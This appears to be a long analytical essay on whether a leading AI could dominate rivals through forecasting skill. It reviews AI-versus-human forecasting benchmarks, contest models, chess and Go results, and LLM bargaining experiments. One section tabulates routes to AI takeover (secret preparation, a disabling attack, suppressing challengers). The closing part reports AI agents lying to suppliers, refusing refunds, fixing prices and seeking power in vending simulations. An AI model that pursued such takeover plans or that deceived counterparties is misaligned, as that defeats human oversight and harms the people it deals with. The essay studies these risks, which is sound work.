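People who think control can replace prediction often quote a saying credited to von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." The words are probably those of the physicist Freeman Dyson, who, according to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, wrote them when describing a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson's son, George Dyson (2012), gives a slightly different version and dates it to 1948.

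But the idea was certainly von Neumann's. George Dyson also quotes a letter in which von Neumann wrote that weather often begins in unstable situations that people could control, or at least direct, with practical amounts of energy. In January 1946 he and Vladimir Zworykin, a pioneer of television, told a group of meteorologists in Washington that a planned electronic computer might forecast the weather and eventually control it. All Our Yesterdays (2026) recounts that the meeting was supposed to be secret, but the *New York Times* published a detailed report two days later. In 1947 the British meteorologist Ernest Gold went further, suggesting that forecasters might one day use atomic energy to push the atmosphere back towards their forecast, as quoted in the Weather Guys' *Did the notion of numerical weather prediction turn out as originally expected?* (2017).

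Von Neumann thought that control would still require prediction. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he described how a thin layer of dark material could melt ice fields and change the climate, at about the cost of building a railway system. He wrote that the main difficulty was predicting the effects in detail. He expected science to solve this soon and thought that people would probably be intervening in the climate within a few decades.

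Governments have tried to control the weather. AIP's *Climate Modification Schemes* describes American programmes that cost more than $20 million a year in the early 1970s, much of it for seeding clouds with particles to make rain, but never produced convincing results. The American military also seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to bog down North Vietnamese supplies in mud, and stopped in 1972 without success. The US government drastically cut its spending on weather modification between 1972 and 1975, and countries renounced the hostile use of such techniques in a 1976 international convention. Fleming (2006), in *The pathological history of weather and climate modification*, places such projects in cycles of promise and hype that began in the 1830s.

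The cloud seeders lacked most of what control requires. Seeding had only a weak effect on the weather, and they couldn't measure it. A participant quoted by AIP explained in 1974 that natural processes might be causing the same changes as the seeding, or cancelling them, so when it rained, nobody could be sure that the seeding had caused it. Other people also resisted. Communities downwind hired lawyers to argue that somebody had stolen their rain, and someone shot at a seeding plane.

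In lectures in 1985, Freeman Dyson called it "von Neumann's mistake" to think that small pushes could make every unstable motion stable. Dubé and Després quote this and reply that the 1990 method made von Neumann's dream a reality. They are right about lasers and magnetic ribbons, but Dyson is still right about the weather. All these systems are chaotic, but physicists in a laboratory can measure the whole system and turn a knob that affects it, while meteorologists can do neither.

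People can probably shift the climate's averages more easily than they can steer a storm. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated in 1974 that burning sulphur high in the atmosphere from a few flights a day could offset global warming. He also warned that the effects would differ between countries and that nobody could predict all of them. Similarly, a very powerful AI might be able to make everyone poorer or more frightened without being able to choose who wins an election.

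### Which kinds of domination need long forecasts

A leader that relies on control needs a route to power that lets it see its mistakes early and correct them. Some routes allow this much more than others.

| What the leader does | How far it must see ahead | Whether it can correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Out-researches its rivals | To the next experiment | Yes, after every result |
| Breaks into rivals' computers | Minutes to weeks | Usually, until the rivals notice |
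| Prepares a takeover in secret | Months or years, including how rivals will change | Only while the plan stays hidden |
| Disables all its rivals in one attack | Hours or days, but very accurately | Hardly at all |
| Stops new challengers after it has won | As far as the first signs of a challenge | Yes, while it can still overpower them |
| Makes one set of rules permanent | Possibly centuries | Only if it keeps the power to change them |

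Keeping power looks easier than gaining it, at least for a system that can watch everyone. A singleton would not have to predict who will rebel in ten years if it could detect a rebellion in its first week and had enough force to stop it. Distance would weaken this control. If a colony were five light years away, news of a rebellion would take five years to arrive and any response at least five more.

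A sudden attack has the opposite problem, because the leader needs only a short forecast but gets one attempt. If it overlooks a single missile submarine, no later correction will undo the retaliation. Rivals are protected by the difficulty of finding and disabling everything at once. The limits that chaos theory places on long-range prediction offer them little protection against such a short-term plan.

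Long-range forecasts matter most while the leader is ahead but can't yet overpower all its rivals combined. It then has to judge whether other governments will form an alliance, whether its own government will take control of it, and how long its lead will last. It can correct some mistakes as it goes, but a mistake that reveals its intentions may unite everyone against it. How much its intelligence helps during this period depends on how well it can predict what people and governments will do.

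## How well AI systems now predict world events

Since 2024, researchers have tested how well AI systems predict what people and governments will do by asking both the systems and skilled human forecasters for the probabilities of future events. In mid-2025 the best human forecasters were clearly ahead. By the summer of 2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up.

Some researchers had announced this result earlier, after testing models on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting website Metaculus, argues against trusting such tests because the answers can leak into a model's training data or the web pages it searches, and a model can't reliably pretend not to know something. One claim that an AI had matched human forecasters did not hold up on a different set of questions. Most of the results below come from live tests, where nobody knew the answers in advance.

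### How the tests keep score

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Some researchers convert the result to a Brier Index, on which higher is better:

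Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100.

The *head-to-head score* compares two forecasters by the probability each gave to the outcome that occurred. For a bot and a professional forecaster it is

100 × ln(bot's probability / professional's probability)

If the bot gives an event a 50% chance, the professional gives it 60%, and the event happens, the bot scores about −18. A score of zero means they did equally well.

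### Ten professionals against ten bots

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which Metaculus uses the head-to-head score. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The questions covered politics, business, science and other subjects. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records on Metaculus answered 99 of them.

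Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

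| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.25%. If the bots and the professionals were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

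This doesn't prove that the two sides are equally good, because the margin of error in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either could have been somewhat better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also ranked everyone individually. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, so adding the weaker bots to the ten best made the forecasts much worse.

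### Superforecasters and the Metaculus Cup

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's president is Philip Tetlock, whose advice Barak and Edelman quoted. Half the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

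In April 2026, superforecasters still led AI systems on ForecastBench's market questions, scoring 80.3 to the nearest system's 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system had also become the first AI to score higher than superforecasters on the market questions. The institute thought the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

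In October, the economist Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters scored 68.9 on the Brier Index and the best specialised AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models without special preparation scored a little over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% probability to every event that went on to happen would also score 68.9. Harford notes that this is much better than guessing but far short of perfect foresight.

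The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that both people and AI systems enter. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus users then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. A bot won it for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026, reprinted from *The Economist*).

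Luck strongly affects the results over fifty questions, and only two of spring's top ten people were in the top ten again partway through the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote that Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. The win is weaker evidence than the FutureEval comparison, where the professionals were still very slightly ahead that summer.

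### Are the comparisons fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, has made the most detailed objections to ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human scores all come from July 2024, when superforecasters working largely alone answered one set of questions. The AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set is. The institute admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

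The design also favours the humans in one way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that it compares a single AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast.

FutureEval largely avoids the problem of outdated human scores because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same week. The professionals can also talk to one another. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human scores fresh and noted that the professionals had led by a large margin. Metaculus's analyses of the two 2026 seasons, published in September and December, show that the professionals no longer had that lead.

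The objection about market prices is harder to answer. ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market's probability from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would do by submitting that probability unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of entries, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

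| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Most models therefore made the price less accurate by adjusting it. The test models in the first row could not look up the news, so their score of 51.5 reflects their limited knowledge of current events more than poor reasoning.

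Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and finds that leading models added almost no information to the market price, and that newer, larger models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though that comparison rests on a single round of human forecasts. The *Financial Times* got a similar result when it tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's past interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers.

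People saw the market prices on ForecastBench too, and some superforecasters wrote that they had used them. Cassi's system beat the prices by about as much as the superforecasters did, so it probably does more than copy. The objection still matters a great deal for a contest between AI systems, because anyone can read a market price, and a system that mostly repeats it gives its owner little advantage over a rival. There is also no public market on a rival's secret plans, which a leader would most want to predict.

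People can still beat the markets on some political questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races on the day before the November election. If the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket, a large prediction market, had 0.101 (lower is better). The superforecasters would also have been ahead if she lost. The sample is small, the races partly depend on the same national mood, and the company did not include an AI system in the comparison.

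### Most of the questions are short-range

FutureEval's spring questions were all due to be settled within about five months. Good Judgment adds in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the ForecastBench questions settled so far lean towards short periods and subjects with plenty of data, such as weather and finance. By Dominus's count, half of the market questions also had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered the outcomes nearly certain.

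Barak and Edelman's claim that a better forecaster's advantage shrinks as events get further away remains largely untested, because an average over questions that mostly end within months can't show whether the advantage shrinks. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare strong and weak models on the same kinds of question at several distances, perhaps a week, a year and five years ahead. If the strong model's lead disappeared at five years, extra intelligence would add little to a long secret plan.

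A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers much longer periods, though its forecasts came from crowds. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study examined about a million questions, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds expected, but the forecasts were biased in some of the most consequential areas. Getting these rates right is easier than it sounds. If war breaks out in 3% of disputes, someone who forecasts 3% every time will get the rate right without knowing which disputes are dangerous.

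### Choosing between actions

A leader planning its next move needs *conditional* forecasts of what will happen if it takes a particular action, such as the chance that a rival will attack if the leader builds a new data centre. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement, but in November they still thought the systems were worse at this than top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

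Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose countries mostly form alliances when they already feel threatened. In the invented figures below, half the years are tense and half are calm.

| | Chance of forming an alliance | Risk of attack with an alliance | Risk of attack without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense year | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Calm year | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| All years | 50% | 16.2% | 7.6% |

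An alliance reduces the risk of attack in both kinds of year. But a forecaster who knows only the overall figures will correctly say that a country with an alliance is about twice as likely to be attacked. A government that took this as advice would avoid alliances and make itself less safe. It needs a *causal* forecast, which estimates what an alliance would change if everything else stayed the same.

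Alexander's experts suggested building causal forecasts out of many conditional ones. An AI could estimate the risk for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the year is tense, and then see how the risk changes when only the alliance changes. The 1,024 combinations are far too many for a human team, but a machine could work through them with fairly little compute. The method still fails if an important fact is left out. At least one company does something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

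Causal forecasts are hard to test because history runs only once. The institute is trying to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it made. Good results would show that an AI can forecast the effects of decisions in a world with fixed rules, but this ability may not carry over to governments.

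### Forecasting AI progress itself

How long a leader can safely wait depends on how quickly its rivals will catch up, so it has to forecast AI progress, which forecasters have a poor record of predicting. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance early in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the one about fluid flow.

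A single surprise doesn't prove a 5% forecast wrong, since such events should happen one time in twenty. A forecast can also be low because of how the question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* covers a similar question that counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The Institute waits at least two years after publication, so Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed, gave only a 2% chance by 2027. He gave 40% by 2030, about twice the median of the other superforecasters and experts on the panel.

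Small print can't explain all the other misses. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared many forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

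The researcher Ajeya Cotra revised her forecasts even sooner. In January 2026 she guessed that by December the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that a model released within weeks had already reached about 12 hours, and concludes that her forecast was much too low. By July, AI had also matched the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. In February, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat that score by 2028, and the median member of the public had expected it to do so by 2033.

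Forecasts of AI progress have been both too low and too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for two of five technical tests, but they expected AI companies to earn about half as much as the companies actually did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

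Todd found that the leaders of AI companies did better than the superforecasters, though they were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. Their better record may come more from seeing their own unreleased systems than from skill at forecasting. A leading developer could have a similar advantage over its rivals, since it knows what its next model can do. But it would know much less about its rivals' models, and could misjudge them as the United States misjudged the Soviet bomb project.

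### How much room is left above the best people

The results are strong evidence against the idea that forecasting needs a kind of human judgement that machines can't acquire. A year before he wrote about the summer Cup, de Neufville thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. He now believes that people often use judgement because they don't have time for a proper analysis, and that an AI can do the analysis. To answer one Cup question, for example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

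But matching the best human forecasters doesn't show that an AI can far surpass them. We would also expect this result if Narayanan and Kapoor were right that people are already close to the limit in political forecasting.

The scores alone don't show how much better forecasts could get. If every event in a test really had either an 11% or an 89% chance of happening, even a forecaster who knew each event's probability would score only about 69 on the Brier Index, because the outcomes would still depend partly on chance. Superforecasters and the best AI systems now score almost exactly that. But if more careful research could have revealed most of the outcomes in advance, a better forecaster could score far higher.

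There are some reasons to expect AI forecasters to improve further. De Neufville reports that they still can't open some web pages, sometimes misuse probability and are sometimes too sure of their reasoning. Developers can probably fix at least the first problem. Metaculus found that leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month on its scale, though its review warned that improvement could speed up or level off. Alexander expects that we will have a good idea within a year of whether AI forecasters will stop at the human level, and that we will know within two years.

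AI has proved mathematical results that specialists had failed to prove for decades, but it has achieved nothing comparable in predicting world events. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to foresee politics far better than people do is therefore assuming that AI forecasting will keep improving.

### Who has the skill

A contest between AI systems also depends on how many of them can forecast this well. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in FutureEval's spring tournament, and the scores of those ten were too close for Metaculus to say which was best. Some successful bots took less than 40 hours to build. In one company's tests on past questions, an openly available model with extra training matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Alexander paid the company FutureSearch $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, and a human superforecaster gave him much the same answer.

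An advantage in prediction markets can disappear quickly when others get similar tools. A founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. If so, its forecasts must have been more accurate than the market's prices. But the founder said it couldn't do this again, because it had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

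All these forecasters used models that their developers had released or entered in a public test. A developer could have a much better model that it keeps private. A government could also give an ordinary model intercepted messages and satellite images that its rivals don't have, and that model might then predict the rivals' next move better than a more capable system limited to the news.

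## What a lead in skill is worth against numbers, resources and luck

Resources, numbers and luck can make up for a lack of skill in many other contests, just as secret information can make up for a weaker forecasting model. Three simple models give a rough idea of how much of each a less skilled side needs.

### Skill against resources

Economists often describe a contest with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 to study lobbying:

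p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here p is one side's chance of winning, a is its strength, and b is the other side's strength. Suppose strength is skill multiplied by resources, so a side with twice the skill needs half the resources to be just as strong. The number m sets how reliably the stronger side wins. At m = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and luck matters less as m grows.

| One side's position | Chance of winning at m = 1 | Chance of winning at m = 5 |
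|---|---|---|
| Twice the skill, equal resources | 67% | 97% |
| Twice the skill, a third of the resources | 40% | 12% |
| Four times the skill, a third of the resources | 57% | 81% |

A side with twice its rival's skill and a third of its resources has a strength of 2 against 3. It wins 40% of the time when luck matters a lot, but only about 12% of the time when luck matters little. Reducing the role of luck helps the more skilled side only if its advantage in skill outweighs the other side's advantage in resources. Otherwise, it has a better chance of winning when luck matters more.

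Lobbying and advertising probably work roughly like m = 1, since spending a little more slightly improves the chance of winning. An auction is near the other extreme, because the highest bidder wins even if the margin is a dollar. Nobody knows the value of m for a struggle between AI powers, or how to tell whether one system has twice the skill of another.

The formula also assumes that resources can always replace skill, but for some tasks they can't. Many specialists worked for decades without finding the proof of local smoothing that OpenAI's model found. In the FutureEval forecasting tournament, adding 264 weaker bots to the ten best made the joint forecasts much worse.

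### Skill against numbers

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what numbers are worth in a battle where every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Let A and B be the numbers of units still fighting on each side, and let α and β be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units. Then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

The quantity αA² − βB² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with the larger value of quality × numbers² wins. This result is called Lanchester's square law. A force with three times the numbers can offset an enemy's ninefold advantage in quality, because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

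Suppose 100 advanced drones, each four times as effective as an enemy drone, meet 300 enemy drones. Under Lanchester's square law, the advanced side's fighting strength is 4 × 100² = 40,000 and the enemy's is 300² = 90,000. The advanced side loses every drone, and about 224 enemy drones survive. But if the 300 arrive in three waves of 100, the advanced drones beat every wave and still have 50 left. A coalition of weaker rivals against a leading AI therefore loses much of the benefit of its numbers if its members don't attack together.

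Numbers also matter less when only a few units can fight at once, as in a mountain pass, or when gunners shell an area without seeing their targets. Quality and numbers then trade off evenly, so three times the numbers offsets only an opponent's threefold advantage in quality. Hacking may not fit either version, because a thousand attackers who can't find a flaw do no more damage than one.

For AI systems, numbers mostly means how many copies a side can run, which depends on its chips. A laggard with three times as many chips as the leader could run three times as many copies of a similarly sized model. If the square law applied, the leader's copies would have to be nine times as good to match them. But if the leader also had more chips, it would have the advantage in both quality and numbers.

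### A small edge repeated many times

If a player has a 55% chance of winning each round and the rounds are independent, the player wins a majority of 11 rounds about 63% of the time, a majority of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9% of the time. Casinos make money this way, as do traders who place thousands of small bets. An AI that was slightly better at pricing goods or finding customers could get the same benefit from repetition.

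A small edge in each round makes overall victory likely only if the player can lose some rounds and still win. A leader that prepares a takeover in secret may have to get past every inspection. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round wins ten in a row only about once in 400 attempts, and even a player with a 95% chance fails to do so four times in ten.

A much better player can also lose a single round. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes how a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat Andrey Esipenko, one of the world's strongest grandmasters. Under the usual chess rating formula, which is Tullock's formula in another form, a player rated 800 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 1%. Upsets this large are bound to happen occasionally when people play millions of games, and chess journalists naturally write about them.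 Esipenko would almost certainly have won a hundred-game match.

### Chess with a piece missing

Chess programs have been far better than people for decades, so strong players can hope to beat them only with a head start. In an odds game, the program starts without one of its pieces. The piece is a resource in the sense of Tullock's formula, so these games measure fairly directly how large a shortfall in resources a large lead in skill can make up for.

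Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games that a version of the open-source chess program Leela started without one of its rooks. Its opponents ranged from good club players to an international master, the title below grandmaster. They had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Everyone who beat Leela played with an accuracy of at least 97%, as rated by another program, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

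Leela does even better when people have less time to think. Playing without a rook in games with about three minutes per player, it scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that people play about 600 rating points better against it with the longer time limit. At that slower pace, the project expects Leela to be evenly matched without a rook against an international master rated about 2400, and without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

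Later matches used a larger handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win a match of 30 fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players at this speed, won the prize with a total score of 20–14, after losing on his first day.

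These are large handicaps for chess, but they are small next to the three-to-one disadvantage in the table. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side starts with 39. Without a rook, Leela has 34 points against 39, and in the queen-for-knight games it has 30 against 36. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who wrote about the challenge, thinks these values suit the end of a game better than the beginning. Even so, the human starts with perhaps a fifth more material, and nobody would expect Leela to beat a grandmaster with three times as much.

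Leela also wins partly because it is trained to exploit human mistakes. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, lucario6607 explains that the developers create hundreds of thousands of training games in which a network plays a piece down against another network that imitates human play. Leela therefore learns to play moves that a human is likely to answer badly. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a TalkChess forum thread about its games against grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one member describes Leela as playing the trickiest move instead of the strongest, and suspects that this would work less well against other programs. The results are thus good evidence that a superhuman system could beat people who had somewhat more resources, but weaker evidence about how it would fare against a rival AI that doesn't make human mistakes.

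### Blind spots in Go programs

The models above describe each side's skill with a single number, but a player can be excellent overall and still have a serious weakness. KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, can beat any human in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though they did not play Go well. They led KataGo into unusual positions, often with stones arranged in a loop, where it made serious mistakes. With no further training, the programs could also beat other superhuman Go programs the same way. Human experts learned the trick too and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

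Developers have found this weakness very hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training a program on hand-made examples of the trick, training it against a series of new attackers, and building it on a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attackers found another version of the same trick.

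A weaker system might therefore beat a much more capable one without catching up with it. This is one of the better reasons to doubt that the most capable system must win, particularly because a reliable Go program should be easy to build. The rules never change, and developers can generate as many practice games as they like.

But the attackers could train against KataGo itself, an advantage that a laggard might lack. A laggard could train against a model that the leader sells to the public, or against a stolen copy, but not against one that the leader keeps secret. The leader could also look for blind spots in its rivals' systems, probably with more computing power than they have. And unlike a Go program that loses a game, a state whose defences fail in this way may not get another chance to fix them.

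### Unequal language models at the bargaining table

Since 2025, researchers have set stronger language models against weaker ones. Most of these experiments involve bargaining, where each side's gains are easy to measure.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had models haggle over real products such as electronics, cars and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. In one comparison, the strong model was DeepSeek-R1 and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models from Alibaba. Weak buyers paid a strong seller about 1 to 2% more than a strong buyer did. Weak sellers got 7 to 14% less from a strong buyer than a strong seller did.

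A price difference of a few per cent can make a large difference to profit. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, which completed many deals but earned very little on each. Some weak models also broke their instructions. For example, the smaller Qwen model exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same thing with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell on their behalf in an office marketplace, with $100 each to spend. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

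For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the better model saved buyers or earned sellers roughly an eighth of the price. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

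The people with the weaker agents didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals just as fair as the others rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. If this happened between states, a country could lose a little in every negotiation with the leading AI's owner and see no reason to join a coalition against it.

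### When position matters more than skill

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared the value of a better model with that of a better bargaining position. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Each round of delay reduced the deal's value to both sides. A patient side kept 90% of the value after each round and an impatient side kept as little as 40%, so the impatient side had more reason to give in.

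When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35% of the gains from the deal. When the two models swapped roles, the buyer got 52%, about 17 percentage points more. In the same family of models, the buyer's share rose from about 26% when only the seller was patient to about 67% when only the buyer was, a difference of about 41 points. A better bargaining position was therefore worth more than twice as much as the better model. However, the two models were only one step apart in their developer's range, and a larger gap might have mattered more.

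Overall capability also did not predict which model would win when models from different companies bargained. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the two together captured almost all the available gains. But when it sold to the best OpenAI and Google models, it kept only 27% of the gains on average, the worst result of the three models.

The models exploited strong positions far less than they could have. Game theory predicts that, between perfectly rational players, a very impatient buyer would get about 13% of the gains and a patient buyer facing an impatient seller would get about 91%. In the main experiment, where every model faced a copy of itself, these buyers got 40% and 71%. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found a similar weakness in other models. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and the models tended to concede more from strong positions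 than from weak ones. If future systems learn to use their leverage fully, resources and position could matter more than they did in these experiments.

A system can also understand its opponent well and still fail to control the outcome. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models could mostly work out what the other side wanted but failed to use that knowledge over several rounds of bargaining. Opening offers and reactions to the last move shaped the results more than any longer-term strategy.

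### Diplomacy and vending machines

Bargaining between two parties leaves out alliances, which could matter a great deal to a leading AI. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. The game has no dice, and a player usually needs help from others to make much progress.

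*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose language models by having each play France in 20 games. Larger models scored higher on average, and the smallest scored lowest. The two best were OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but their relations with the other players were very different. Even with a large army, o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours, much like the leading sea powers that Levy and Thompson studied, which grew strong without provoking many coalitions.

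Other Diplomacy experiments remove the negotiation. In *DipLLM* (2025), one agent plays against six copies of another, and none of them can send messages. This measures tactical skill well, but the six copies can't openly agree to stop a player that gets too far ahead.

Vending-Bench Arena, created by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, is more like a small economy. Each model runs a vending machine at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to Futurism. The models order stock and set prices, and they can email, pay and trade with one another. The model with the most money at the end of a simulated year wins.

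The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 finished behind Sol even though it held first place in the solo version of the test, where it turned $500 into an average of $11,182 over five runs. The $400 gap between Sol and Opus 5 in one round could easily be luck, but Kimi K3 finished with less than half as much as either.

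A newer model does not always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 did worse than earlier Claude models both alone and against rivals. The company also found none of the deception and power-seeking it had seen in several of those models, though Opus 4.8 still sometimes fixed prices. A contest in April suggests that honest tactics can still win. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

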